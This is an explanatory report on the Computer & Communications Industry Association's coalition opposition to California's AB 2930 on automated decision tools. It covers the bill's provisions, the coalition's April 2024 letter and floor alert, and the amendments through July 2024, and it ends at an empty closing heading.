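# CCIA's Opposition to California's AB 2930 on Automated Decision Tools

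## What AB 2930 proposed and who CCIA is

AB 2930 was a California bill on automated decision tools, the AI systems that companies and public agencies use to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda, introduced it in February 2024. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, joined a business coalition in opposing it. The Assembly passed the bill, but it went to the Senate's inactive file on August 31, 2024, and died when the session ended without a Senate floor vote.

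### CCIA and its lobbying in Sacramento

Seven technology executives started CCIA in 1972, by its own account, and moved it from California to Washington three years later. It also has offices in Brussels and the United Kingdom. CCIA has sometimes supported government action against large technology firms. It backed the antitrust case against IBM in the 1970s and worked with regulators before a judge ruled against Microsoft in 1999. It says its members employ more than 1.6 million people.

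CCIA's home page in January 2021 listed 27 member companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Intel, Intuit, Pinterest, Samsung, Stripe, Twitter and Uber. The list is three years older than the dispute over AB 2930, so it shows the kind of company CCIA represented but may not match its 2024 membership. Such companies had reason to care about the bill because many of them build AI systems and all of them hire people. But the technology industry was divided. Microsoft and Workday, which sells human-resources software, registered in support of AB 2930, and neither was on CCIA's 2021 list.

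CCIA advocates in Sacramento partly under its own name. On April 23, CCIA (2024) announced that its State Policy Director, Khara Boender, would submit written statements and testify against up to five bills, including one on pricing algorithms and one on deceptive election content, but not AB 2930. In June, CCIA (2024) announced testimony on three bills, again including the one on election content.

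CCIA opposed AB 2930 through a coalition. Ronak Daylami, a policy advocate at the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), signed the coalition's letter of April 9, 2024, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2024), on behalf of 21 organizations, including CCIA, other technology groups, insurers, retailers, hotels and staffing firms. The letter presents the coalition's shared arguments and mentions CCIA only as a member. CCIA's website also carries the coalition's *Floor Alert* (2024), an undated appeal to legislators to reject the bill.

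The California Target Book, a political data service, reproduces CCIA's lobbying disclosure for April to June 2024, which is separate evidence that CCIA lobbied on AB 2930. The entry lists the bill as one of 33 and gives only bill numbers, so it doesn't show how much effort CCIA spent on this one.

### What an automated decision tool does

An automated decision tool takes in data about a person and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or decision. Many such tools are trained on records of past decisions, which are the usual source of bias. If the records reflect prejudice or an unequal workforce, the tool's outputs tend to reflect it too.

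Amazon's abandoned hiring system is the standard example. *Automated decision tools* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, recounts the case, drawing on a 2018 Reuters report. In the early 2010s Amazon considered automating part of its hiring. It trained a system on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. The system learned the pattern and excluded women from the pool of acceptable candidates. Amazon noticed that the ratings were not gender-neutral and dropped the approach in 2015.

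Amazon found the fault by examining its own system. A woman the system rejected could hardly have found it, because she would have seen only her own rejection, not the pattern. Much of AB 2930 would have required that kind of internal examination and given a state agency the right to see the results.

Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that produced this analysis, so its source was sympathetic to the bill. Even so, the committee's staff wrote that using an automated decision tool is "in many cases, a good thing", and gave the example of a breast-cancer screening system. The developer reported that, in a test on more than 275,000 cases, the system matched radiologists as a second reader of scans and cut their workload by at least 30 percent.

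### The bill as introduced

Bauer-Kahan modeled the bill on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued on October 4, 2022. The Blueprint contains five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Her bill turned all of them into legal duties except data privacy, on which California had already legislated extensively.

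Almost everything in the February 15 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024) depends on a few definitions. The bill defined an *automated decision tool* as a system that used AI and had been specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make consequential decisions or to be a "controlling factor" in making them. The bill therefore probably would not have covered a general-purpose chatbot until somebody adapted it for such a purpose.

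The bill defined a *consequential decision* as one that had a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a person's life and concerned government benefits, government penalties or one of thirteen listed areas. These areas included employment, education, housing, utilities, health care, financial services, criminal justice, voting, and private arbitration and mediation.

The bill did not define "controlling factor", a phrase that had also appeared in a predecessor bill a year earlier. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2023), committee staff suggested that the phrase meant the tool's output must ultimately determine the decision, so that a significantly different output would have led to a different result. Their example was a credit score that could outweigh everything else in a home-loan application. This is a fairly demanding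 standard, and Bauer-Kahan loosened it within two months of introducing AB 2930.

*Algorithmic discrimination* meant that a tool "contributes to unjustified differential treatment or impacts" disfavoring people because of race, sex, age, disability or another trait that state law protects. A *developer* was whoever designed, coded or produced the tool, or substantially modified an AI system for use in consequential decisions. A *deployer* was whoever used the tool to make those decisions. Both terms covered state and local agencies as well as businesses.

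For example, a retailer with 400 employees might buy a résumé screener from a software vendor. The screener scores each application and rejects everyone below a cutoff, and recruiters read the rest. Because hiring is a listed decision, the screener would have been an automated decision tool, with the vendor as its developer and the retailer as its deployer. If the retailer had instead substantially modified a general AI system to screen applicants, it would have been both developer and deployer, with both sets of duties.

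The vendor must give the retailer a statement of the screener's intended uses, along with documentation of its known limitations (including foreseeable risks of discrimination), the type of data used to train it, and how the vendor evaluated it before selling it. The vendor may withhold trade secrets. It must also complete its own impact assessment.

By January 1, 2026, and every year after that, the retailer must perform a separate *impact assessment*. This is a written evaluation that covers:

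- the screener's purpose, intended benefits and uses;
- its outputs, and how they enter into hiring decisions;
- the type of data it collects from applicants and processes;
- whether the retailer's use matches the uses the vendor intended;
- potential adverse impacts on people because of any of eleven traits, among them race, sex, age, religion, disability and veteran status;
- the safeguards against foreseeable discrimination that the retailer knows about;
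- how a person will use or monitor the screener;
- how the retailer has tested, or will test, its validity or relevance.

The retailer could do all this itself, since the bill did not require an outside auditor. It would need a new assessment "as soon as feasible" after any update that materially changed the screener's principal use or expected outcome. The bill's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered more traits than the assessment had to analyze, adding reproductive health and any other classification that state law protects, so a retailer could complete every item and still miss a form of discrimination that the bill prohibited.

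The retailer must also set up a *governance program*, meaning standing safeguards against discrimination, scaled to the company's size and resources and to the cost of the available methods. It must put at least one employee in charge. If that employee raises a good-faith concern that the screener breaks the law, the retailer must investigate promptly and completely. It must also review its practices every year and keep its assessments for two years. It must publish a summary of the types of tools it uses and how it manages the risks, but not the assessments themselves.

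Applicants have to receive notice before or when the retailer uses the screener on them. The notice includes the tool's purpose, the retailer's contact details, and a plain-language description of how the tool works and which parts of the process involve people.

The right to opt out was much narrower than the right to notice. It applied only if the retailer based a decision solely on the screener's output and an alternative was "technically feasible", a phrase the bill did not define and the coalition criticized. Applicants below the cutoff would qualify, because no recruiter looks at their résumés and having a recruiter read them is an obvious alternative. If recruiters read every résumé with the score beside it and made their own judgment, applicants could not opt out, but the retailer would still have to notify them wherever the score was a controlling factor.

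These duties all concern process. The bill's only rule about results barred deployers from using a tool that resulted in algorithmic discrimination. The ban applied regardless of intent or paperwork, so a retailer whose screening tool behaved as Amazon's did would have been in violation even if it had done every required assessment correctly, unless it could justify the difference in treatment.

Deployers with fewer than 25 employees would have been exempt from the impact assessment and the governance program, but they would still have had to give notice, honor opt-outs, publish the summary and obey the ban. They would have lost the exemption if their tool had affected more than 999 people in a year. For example, an employer with 20 employees that used a tool to screen 1,500 applications in a year would have had the same duties as the large retailer. Developers had no small-business exemption.

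Public bodies would have enforced the bill. The Civil Rights Department (CRD), the state agency that enforces California's anti-discrimination laws, could investigate complaints and demand an impact assessment, which the retailer had to hand over within seven days or risk an administrative fine. The bill exempted only the trade secrets in an assessment from the California Public Records Act, so the public could have asked the CRD for the rest. The attorney general, district attorneys, county counsel, city attorneys and some city prosecutors could sue over any violation and seek a civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation involving algorithmic discrimination. Before suing for an injunction, they had to give the company 45 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem. A rejected applicant could complain to the CRD but could not sue under the bill.

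### AB 331, the first attempt

That last restriction was new. Bauer-Kahan had introduced a very similar bill, AB 331, on January 30, 2023. It cleared the Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees but stalled in the Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost. According to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *AB 331*, the committee held the bill on May 18, 2023, and it formally died on January 31, 2024, two weeks before Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930. Politico reporter Eric He (2024) wrote in *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* that the first attempt failed "amid broad industry opposition". That describes the circumstances fairly, but it does not establish that the opposition led the committee to hold the bill.

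AB 331 would have let anyone sue a developer or deployer for compensatory damages from 2026 onward. AB 2930 dropped this private right of action and left civil suits to public attorneys. AB 331 also required companies to send each impact assessment to the CRD within 60 days of finishing it, and let the department share assessments with other state bodies. AB 2930 required companies to provide an assessment only when the department asked for it, and removed the sharing provision. Committee staff saw a problem with this because public prosecutors were now responsible for suing over algorithmic discrimination, but it was unclear how they would get the evidence.

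Other changes were smaller. The first assessments would have been due in 2026, a year later than under AB 331, and several open-ended lists of consequential decisions became closed ones. In employment, for example, AB 331 had covered "worker management" generally, with pay, hiring and task allocation as examples, whereas AB 2930 covered only the types of decision it named. Most of the changes favored business, but AB 2930 as introduced omitted AB 331's preemption clause, which would have stopped cities and counties from making their own rules on impact assessments.

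CCIA had also opposed AB 331, again by signing a joint letter. CalChamber sent that letter, *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023), on April 4, 2023, on behalf of 18 organizations. Only eight of them, including CCIA, also signed the 2024 letter.

CCIA (2023) also issued its own statement on the earlier bill on April 11, 2023, the day of the first committee hearing. It announced that it had signed and summarized the reasons: the private right of action, the administrative penalties, the limited right to cure (the period in which a company can fix a violation before being sued), and the prospect of confusion and conflict with other laws. By February 2024, Bauer-Kahan had removed the private right of action but kept the administrative penalties and a right to cure that applied only to injunctions.

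## The five objections in the April 2024 letter

Ronak Daylami of CalChamber sent Bauer-Kahan the letter on behalf of CCIA and 20 other groups on April 9, 2024, a week before the bill's first hearing, and copied the governor's office. Daylami first thanked her for dropping AB 331's private right of action and for adding protection for trade secrets. The coalition opposed the bill "in its current form" and offered to negotiate amendments.

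It also agreed with the bill's aim. Companies must take care to reduce bias in important decisions, Daylami wrote, but people discriminate without software too, and the technology might one day reduce or even eliminate the problem. SIIA, a software trade group, had opened a letter against AB 331 with nearly the same sentences. The coalition feared that overregulation would impede useful tools, such as those that speed up credit approvals or detect fraud. Some of its five objections identify real gaps in the bill's wording, and others depend on misreading it.

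### Scope and definitions

The coalition argued that California already prohibits discrimination by software. It cited the Fair Employment and Housing Act and the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers businesses generally. Both apply regardless of the technology a company uses. The coalition expected AB 2930's new phrase, "unjustified differential treatment or impacts", to cause confusion about what the law allowed.

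The bill did not define "unjustified", so this was a fair complaint, and others made it too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed the bill separately, warned that the new definition could weaken existing protections and lead to expensive lawsuits. According to a later analysis by Senate Judiciary Committee staff, Google wanted the word "unlawful" instead, so that people and software would face the same standard.

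The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff responded to the coalition in an April 23 analysis, which appears on *AB 2930* (2024), a page about the bill by the California news organization CalMatters. The staff doubted that the two statutes covered every field on the bill's list, and named education, utilities and health care as possible gaps. But they called the objection "worth considering" because California's many other anti-discrimination laws arguably cover all the listed fields.

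CalChamber has since repeated the broader claim that existing law is enough, arguing in *Automated Decision-Making Tools* that businesses can already be liable for algorithmic discrimination. A lawsuit against Workday partly supports this. According to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the company in federal court after being rejected from more than 100 jobs he had applied for through its software. Workday says the suit has no merit. Mobley could sue without AB 2930, but he had to infer a pattern without the internal assessments the bill would have required.

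Existing law already requires some of this in hiring. Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an April 3 letter from 15 worker, consumer and civil rights groups, cites federal guidelines on employee selection as requiring validity testing. These groups would support AB 2930 only if Bauer-Kahan strengthened it, and they disagreed with the coalition on almost every point.

One objection was to the definition of an automated decision tool, which the coalition thought would cover systems in which human judgment was the real controlling factor. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which required the tool itself to make the decision or be "a controlling factor" in it. The coalition's best argument was that "a" allows for more than one controlling factor, so a tool might qualify even when a recruiter's judgment mattered as much.

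Consumer Reports and its allies thought the same phrase would let companies escape the bill altogether. A vendor could say in its marketing that the tool was not designed to be a controlling factor, and an employer could have someone rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations. The groups pointed to New York City's AI hiring law, which has a similar limit. Researchers had found few companies carrying out the audits or making the disclosures it requires.

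The phrase came from industry. The Record found closely matching language in a model bill that Workday had circulated and in bills in at least six states. Workday wanted to separate decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person stays in control and accountable. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the 15 groups, called the result "a loophole that swallows the entire law".

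Internet.Works, which represents smaller online platforms, proposed narrowing the phrase further by defining a controlling factor as one that outweighs all other factors combined. Under that test, the bill would not have applied to a score that made up 45 percent of a hiring decision, even if the score determined who got the job.

The coalition also complained that the bill did not define the consequential decisions it listed. This was true of legal services, mediation and voting, which it only named, but the bill did specify which decisions counted in employment, education, utilities and criminal justice. The coalition thought it too rigid to treat every use of AI in recruitment as high-risk. But the bill listed hiring rather than recruitment, and Consumer Reports and its allies found it unclear whether the bill covered targeted job advertisements or searches for people who had not applied.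 They wanted it to cover both, and to leave out the management of existing workers, which they thought needed separate rules written with unions.

Daylami gave two examples of small businesses that the bill might cover. One uses software to judge whether it is ready to expand or needs more staff. The other checks an appointment calendar to see whether it can fit in a customer or a job interview by a certain date. On the coalition's reading, both might be using an automated decision tool and so risk severe fines.

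Neither example fits the definition well. The bill as introduced covered AI systems "specifically developed and marketed" for consequential decisions, or specifically modified for them, as Daylami noted earlier in the letter. An ordinary calendar need not use AI at all, and its maker sells it for tracking appointments, not for deciding who gets a job. The expansion forecast is a closer case because it can lead to hiring, but it assesses the business rather than any applicant. Software that ranked patients for the earliest appointments would probably have qualified, since the bill counted health care decisions as consequential. Even then, the business would have faced the $25,000 civil penalty only if the violation involved discrimination.

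### Assessments, notices and opt-outs

The coalition called the right to opt out unnecessary for developing and using tools responsibly. It also objected to requiring companies to offer an alternative whenever this was "technically feasible". "Anything is technically feasible, with sufficient time and money," Daylami wrote.

The bill's wording elsewhere strengthens this objection. The section on governance programs let companies weigh the "technical feasibility and cost" of the available methods. The opt-out clause mentioned feasibility but not cost, so a court could have concluded that expense did not excuse a company from complying.

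The claim that opt-outs are unnecessary is weaker. A tool can treat groups equally on average and still fail a particular person. Consumer Reports and its allies noted that an analysis of group impacts can miss barriers that people with disabilities face. For them, an alternative process may be the only practical remedy.

The coalition's most dramatic example was an emergency room. Daylami wrote that staff would have to stop vital treatment to tell patients that a tool was helping to set the order of treatment and to offer them a chance to opt out. But the bill let patients opt out only of decisions based "solely" on a tool's output, so they could not have opted out if nurses and doctors used the tool's ranking as one input and set the order themselves. Daylami had stated this condition correctly earlier in the letter but left it out here.

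The bill's notice duty applied whenever a tool was a controlling factor, with no exception for emergencies or unconscious patients. A hospital whose triage tool largely determined the order of treatment would have had trouble complying, although a one-sentence exception could have solved the problem.

Supporters of a stronger bill disliked the word "solely" for the same reason they disliked "controlling factor": a company could avoid the opt-out requirement by having an employee approve each output. They also wanted people to receive an explanation after the decision, which the introduced bill did not require.

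The coalition objected that the bill's impact assessments required developers and deployers each to assess the same tool without knowing what the other knew. A retailer may not understand how its résumé screener works, and the vendor may not know how the retailer has modified it. The bill partly allowed for this by requiring the vendor to document the screener's limitations for the retailer, and each had to describe safeguards only for the risks it knew about. But the vendor also had to analyze the potential adverse impact of "the deployer's use" of the screener, and this duty was not limited to what it knew. A vendor with hundreds of customers could have done little more than guess at some of those uses.

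Consumer Reports and its allies saw the same information gap but wanted to address it with independent auditors who had access to everything relevant. They also wanted to remove the bill's trade-secret protections, which they thought vendors would use to withhold information deployers needed.

The coalition also thought it wasteful to repeat an assessment every year if the tool had not changed. Doing so would have been a burden, especially for smaller companies. But a tool's performance can change when its users or their circumstances do, and the White House *Blueprint* that inspired the bill recommends continuing checks for that reason. The coalition's complaint about updates was less accurate. It said almost any update that changed a tool's use, key functions or expected outcomes would trigger a new assessment, but the bill required a *material* change and did not mention key functions.

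### Confidentiality

The coalition wanted to keep entire assessments out of public records, not just the trade secrets in them. Daylami argued that companies will write less candidly about a tool's risks if they expect outsiders to read the assessments, and that the assessments will become "fodder for litigation".

This concern was reasonable. A rejected applicant could not have sued under AB 2930 but could still have sued under existing civil rights law. If the CRD had asked the employer for its assessment, the applicant's lawyer could have requested a copy and used the employer's own description of the risks as evidence. A cautious employer might therefore have described the risks vaguely.

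The coalition did not mention that, under the bill, giving an assessment to the CRD would not have waived attorney-client privilege or the protection of documents prepared for litigation.

The coalition also wanted limits on how agencies shared assessments with one another, but the introduced bill no longer authorized such sharing. It still referred to assessments shared under "subdivision (d)" of the enforcement section, which had no such subdivision. The reference was probably left over from AB 331.

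Consumer Reports and its allies thought the protections were already too generous. They argued that the Public Records Act has its own exemptions for sensitive and privileged material, so AI companies did not need special ones. This does not resolve the concern about candor, because a plain description of a tool's risks may be neither privileged nor a trade secret.

### Enforcers, fines and the right to cure

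The coalition wanted only the attorney general to enforce AB 2930, not local prosecutors or the CRD. It feared that officials would interpret a vague law differently, so a practice could be legal in one county and illegal in the next.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff thought this unlikely. They wrote that prosecutors would probably rely on assessments and investigations by the CRD and had too few resources to bring weak cases. The prediction is plausible, but the bill did not require prosecutors to go through the CRD or follow its interpretation. Consumer Reports and its allies thought the shortage of resources meant that public lawyers could not enforce the law alone, so they asked Bauer-Kahan to restore private lawsuits.

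The letter is less reliable on fines. Daylami wrote that a $10,000 administrative fine would apply to each violation, and compared it with the maximum under California's privacy law of $2,500, or $7,500 for intentional violations. The coalition suggested that any flaw in an assessment might count as a violation.

In the introduced text, the $10,000 fine was a maximum and applied only to companies that missed the seven-day deadline for giving the CRD an assessment. But Daylami did not mention that each day the company used the tool without submitting the assessment counted as a new violation. A company that used a tool every day and was 30 days late could have been fined up to $300,000.

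The Judiciary Committee's staff added that the CRD had no administrative enforcement branch and would have had to build one before it could collect such fines. Fines were therefore unlikely in the near future, but companies could have faced them once the branch existed.

The coalition's objection to the $25,000 civil penalty was much stronger. The bill set the penalty "per violation" but didn't explain how to count violations. Suppose the retailer's screener unlawfully rejects 200 applicants over 30 days. The penalty is $25,000 if using the screener counts as one violation, $750,000 if each day of use is a violation, and $5 million if each rejected applicant is.

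The bill banned the *use* of a discriminatory tool, which slightly favors a lower count of violations. But the text did not rule out the highest count, and a company could not have known its exposure in advance.

The coalition also objected that companies could face fines without evidence of actual harm to a consumer. This is misleading about the civil penalty, which would have required algorithmic discrimination, meaning that a tool had contributed to treatment or impacts that disfavored people. A prosecutor might not have had to prove that anyone lost money, but would have had to show more than a paperwork error.

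The Judiciary Committee's staff thought a $25,000 penalty was not disproportionate to a proven claim, because a biased tool could keep a family out of safe housing or lead to the wrong medical treatment. That is a good defense of the penalty for a single claim, but it does not address cases where a court multiplies the penalty by hundreds of applicants.

The coalition called the bill's right to cure "inadequate and illusory". A public attorney could not seek an injunction if the company accused of a violation fixed it within the 45-day notice period and said so in a written statement under penalty of perjury.

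Daylami gave two reasons for calling this illusory. The first, that a cure had no effect on the other remedies, is correct. If the retailer withdrew its screener ten days after notice and signed the statement, a city attorney could still have sued for the $25,000 or the $5 million, plus legal fees. A cure would have helped more with violations that did not involve discrimination, such as a missing notice to applicants, because they carried no civil penalty.

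The second reason was mistaken. Daylami wrote that a company also had to promise that no further violations would occur, and that no company could realistically do so with such complex technology. AB 331 had required that promise, and AB 2930's summary still mentioned it, but AB 2930's cure provision required only a statement that the company had cured the violation. Politico had reported the change four days before Daylami sent the letter, noting that opponents of AB 331 had asked for it. The Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out that a company could comply simply by no longer using the tool.

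Consumer Reports and its allies opposed any right to cure. They blamed the right to cure in California's privacy law for limiting enforcement to one action in that law's first four years.

### Local rules and state agencies

The coalition wanted a preemption clause like the one in AB 331. Daylami wrote that California has 58 counties and 482 municipalities, and that even a quarter of them (135 local governments) could create a confusing set of rules. A company might have to assess the same tool many times, or be allowed to use it in one city but not in the next.

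The coalition did not name a California city or county that had such a rule or planned one. But New York City's hiring law shows that a city can regulate these tools, so a local rule in California was plausible. Preemption would have prevented stricter rules as well as conflicting ones, and the coalition did not discuss this drawback.

The coalition was more worried about state agencies "getting ahead of the Legislature and Governor". In March 2024 the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) had voted 3–2 to advance draft regulations on automated decisions. The coalition thought the draft regulations exceeded the agency's authority. The Civil Rights Council, part of the CRD, was also working on rules for AI in employment. The coalition hoped that AB 2930 would include some protection against agencies that went too far.

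Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that the CPPA's draft did overlap with the bill on risk assessments, notice before use and opt-outs, and they suggested that Bauer-Kahan align the two. The CPPA was acting on a mandate from voters, who had ordered regulations on access and opt-out rights for automated decisions when they passed Proposition 24 in 2020. Daylami acknowledged this mandate, but its scope was in dispute.

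This objection also fits poorly with the coalition's first one. If existing civil rights law is the right way to address algorithmic discrimination, an agency has to work out how that law applies to software. The Civil Rights Council was doing that for employment, and the coalition cited that work as another source of confusion.

### Microsoft and Workday on the other side

Two large technology companies disagreed with the coalition's conclusion. Microsoft had taken no position on AB 331 but supported AB 2930. It argued, in comments included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, that responsible companies could lead voluntarily but others would not follow without a law. Like the coalition, it wanted regulation to concentrate on the highest-risk uses, and it thought AB 2930 moved in the right direction. Workday called the bill pragmatic and argued that waiting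 to see how AI developed was unworkable.

Bauer-Kahan told He that Microsoft's support "takes some of the wind out of the sails of opposition", because it showed that a major AI company thought it could comply. When the privacy committee approved the bill 8–3 on April 16, DanvilleSanRamon's *Bauer-Kahan advances legislation to regulate AI* (2024) also highlighted the two companies' support.

Their support is good evidence that large vendors found assessments and notices workable. It is weaker evidence about small companies, which have fewer lawyers and engineers, or about whether the bill would have protected the public. Workday had helped develop the bill and was promoting similar language across the country. It had an interest in one predictable set of rules, and the bill's rules relied on companies' own assessments, without outside auditors or private lawsuits.

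Workday's support also depended on the bill keeping roughly that form. According to Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*, the company later moved from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of amendments. By July 2, neither Workday nor Microsoft was on the Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters.

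## Amendments from April to July 2024 and the floor alert

AB 2930 passed all five of its votes between April and early July 2024. According to CalMatters, the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 8–3 on April 16 and the Judiciary Committee 9–2 on April 23. The Appropriations Committee, which had held AB 331 a year earlier, approved it 11–4 on May 16. The full Assembly passed it 50–14 on May 21, with 16 members not voting, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 9–2 on July 2.

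LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists six amended versions of AB 2930 from April 22 to July 3. The April amendments mostly went against the coalition. The June amendments granted several of its requests but also extended the bill to many more tools.

### April and May: a broader bill

On April 9 the coalition had asked Bauer-Kahan to narrow the definition of an automated decision tool, but the April 22 text widened it. A tool now only had to be a "substantial factor" in a decision, rather than a controlling one. The text also dropped the word "marketed", so a vendor could no longer avoid the bill through its advertising. The tool still had to have been specifically developed or modified for consequential decisions.

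Consumer Reports and its allies had wanted to close both loopholes. But the bill did not define "substantial factor" until June 24, so for two months a company could not have known how much influence was enough to count as one. If the retailer's recruiters read every résumé with the screener's score beside it, the score was probably a substantial factor.

Several other changes on April 22 added to companies' duties:

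- Companies had to assess a new tool before first using or supplying it. Under the introduced bill, a retailer that adopted a screener in February 2026 could have waited until the following January.
- They had to keep assessments for five years instead of two.
- Developers could not supply a tool that resulted in algorithmic discrimination. The earlier ban had covered only deployers.
- The CRD could sue companies itself, and could give the assessments it received to public prosecutors.

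The last of these gave prosecutors a way to get evidence, which committee staff had found they lacked. It also went against the coalition's wish for a single enforcer and less sharing. Two days later, the April 24 text also gave the CRD power to write regulations.

The May 16 amendments helped state agencies rather than businesses. The CRD would set a staggered schedule for agencies, with full compliance by January 1, 2031, but private companies got no extension.

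### The floor alert

The coalition's floor alert on CCIA's website is undated, but its wording suggests it was written between April 22 and June 24. The coalition criticized the term "substantial factor", which was added to the bill on April 22, and objected to daily penalties for sending assessments late to the CRD, which the CPPA replaced as recipient in the June 24 text. The final August version named the CRD again but no longer included the daily penalties.

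Lobbyists write floor alerts for a vote of the full house, and the only such vote between April 22 and June 24 was the Assembly's on May 21, so the coalition probably wrote the alert in the days before that vote. The file's location on CCIA's site indicates June 2024, but that may be when CCIA uploaded it.

The body of the alert does not name CCIA and refers to the signatories only as "the above organizations". CCIA had signed the April letter and put the alert on its own website, so it was very likely one of them.

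Most of the alert condenses the April letter's five objections. The coalition left out the letter's weakest material, including the appointment calendar and emergency room examples and the mistaken claim about the right to cure.

The floor alert added a warning about the daily fines for withholding an assessment, which the April letter had not mentioned. It described "potentially devastating statutory penalties for each day" that a business was late. This was slightly too broad, because the bill imposed fines only for days on which the company used the tool. A company could have stopped the fines by switching the tool off, though that would have been difficult for a lender that relied on it for every application.

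In the alert's other new point, the coalition told legislators that it had recently sent Bauer-Kahan amendments that would address "the vast majority of our concerns". The alert did not include the amendments' wording, so legislators could not have judged from it how much of the bill would remain.

### What the coalition gained in June

Bauer-Kahan amended the bill twice more before its first Senate hearing. The June 3 text addressed the complaint that two companies would have to assess the same tool. It let a deployer use a tool without first assessing it if the developer had done its own assessment, the deployer used the tool only as the developer intended, and the deployer had made no significant updates to it. On June 24 Bauer-Kahan added a fourth condition, that the developer had given the deployer the required documentation.

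The retailer could therefore have bought its screener and relied on the vendor's assessment, at least at first. The exemption covered an assessment "before using" the tool, so the retailer might still have had to do one every year afterward. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff read the exemption more broadly, as removing the deployer's duty whenever the conditions were met.

The June 24 text contained the most important concession. It replaced "unjustified differential treatment or impacts" with "unlawful discrimination", defined as a violation of the Unruh Act, the Fair Employment and Housing Act or any other state or federal law against discrimination. Senate staff wrote that this responded to businesses' concerns about clarity. The change also largely addressed the coalition's complaint that the bill invented a new kind of discrimination. But the definition included the phrase "including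 differential treatment or impacts", and a court would have had to decide whether that covered otherwise legal treatment.

The same text exempted entire assessments from public records requests, while earlier versions had protected only trade secrets. A rejected applicant's lawyer could no longer have obtained the retailer's assessment through a records request to the agency. It also gave companies 30 days instead of seven to hand over an assessment.

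The amendments extended the exemption for small deployers from those with fewer than 25 employees to those with fewer than 55. An employer with 40 workers would have been exempt from the assessment and the governance program if its tools had affected no more than 999 people in the previous year. It would still have had to notify applicants.

The June 24 text made two smaller changes that also favored business. It removed the CRD's power to write regulations, which had been in the bill for only two months, and expanded an exemption for cybersecurity technology to cover tools that detect fraud, identity theft and other illegal activity. The coalition had said overregulation would impede fraud detection, among other uses.

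These concessions came a few weeks after the probable date of the alert, so the coalition's offer of amendments may have prompted them. However, other businesses had made some of the same requests, and the Senate staff did not attribute the changes to the coalition in particular.

### What the coalition lost in June

The June 24 text also removed the requirement that a tool be specifically developed or modified for consequential decisions. Any AI system now qualified if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in one. The text finally defined a substantial factor as an element "capable of altering the outcome" of the decision-making process. That standard is easy to meet, since even a score that made up 10 percent of a hiring decision could change the outcome between closely matched candidates.

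After the change, a manager who asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would have been using an automated decision tool. The chatbot's maker might have become a developer, with a duty to assess its product for a use it had never planned. The change also made the coalition's calendar example less far-fetched. If an applicant missed out on an interview because an AI calendar found no free slot, the business could no longer have replied that the software was designed for something else.

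People affected by a decision gained new rights. Before the decision, the deployer had to tell them which personal characteristics the tool measured and how, and summarize the latest assessment's findings. Afterward, the deployer had to explain the main factors behind the decision and the tool's role in it, and let them correct wrong data. Deployers had to provide all this in English and in every other language spoken by at least 1 percent of Californians.

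Consumer Reports moved from conditional to full support, citing the broad definition of "substantial factor" and the new explanations among its reasons, but still asked for a stronger bill. These provisions were additional burdens for the coalition, which had called the original notices and opt-outs unworkable.

Developers had to give deployers the results of their assessments as well as documentation about the tool. This narrowed the information gap that both the coalition and its critics had described. But assessments now had to address all reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, not only known ones. They also had to cover every legally protected trait, so the bill's list of things to check now matched its definition of discrimination.

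The coalition had complained in April that the CPPA was exceeding its authority, but the bill now gave the agency more authority by having it receive assessments and impose the $10,000 fines. The CPPA (2024) also had reservations, noting in July that the bill had "significant overlap" with other provisions.

### A different kind of ban

One June 24 change did not clearly favor either side. Before it, the bill barred deployers from using a tool that *resulted in* algorithmic discrimination. The amended bill required a deployer to stop using a tool if its own assessment identified a "reasonable risk" of discrimination, and allowed it to resume once it had mitigated the risk. Developers had a similar duty not to supply such a tool.

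Consumer Reports welcomed this rule, which had the advantage of requiring a company to act before anyone was harmed. But it also made the ban depend on what the company's own assessment found. Suppose the retailer's screener rejected women unfairly and the retailer's assessment missed the problem. Under the February text, the retailer would have violated AB 2930 unless it could justify the difference. Under the June text, it would not have violated the ban, although the rejected women could still have sued under existing civil rights law.

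The June 3 exemption widened this gap. If the retailer relied on the vendor's assessment, it had no assessment of its own that could trigger the ban. The vendor would have had to withdraw a risky tool from the market, but the bill did not expressly require the retailer to stop using a copy it already had.

The new ban is also relevant to the coalition's argument about candor. It gave companies a reason to describe risks vaguely, because a company that recorded a reasonable risk would have to stop using the tool until it had addressed that risk. Exempting assessments from public records requests removed a different reason for vagueness.

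### The July 2 hearing and the July 3 text

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff called the June amendments "a reasonable compromise". They suggested two further changes based on a law that Colorado's governor had signed on May 17. Bauer-Kahan accepted one of them. Under the July 3 text, a company that withheld trade secrets had to tell the people or organizations concerned and give its reasons.

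The staff also suggested applying the bill to cybersecurity tools when companies used them for consequential decisions. The July 3 text did not include this change, so the broad exemption for fraud detection remained.

By then the coalition had obtained much of what it wanted on confidentiality and the definition of discrimination, but it had made no progress on the other main points. Local prosecutors could still sue, the $25,000 penalty applied to an undefined number of violations, and fixing a problem protected a company only against an injunction. The opt-out still depended on what was "technically feasible", and cities could make their own rules.

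### Google, EFF, the ACLU and the industry groups

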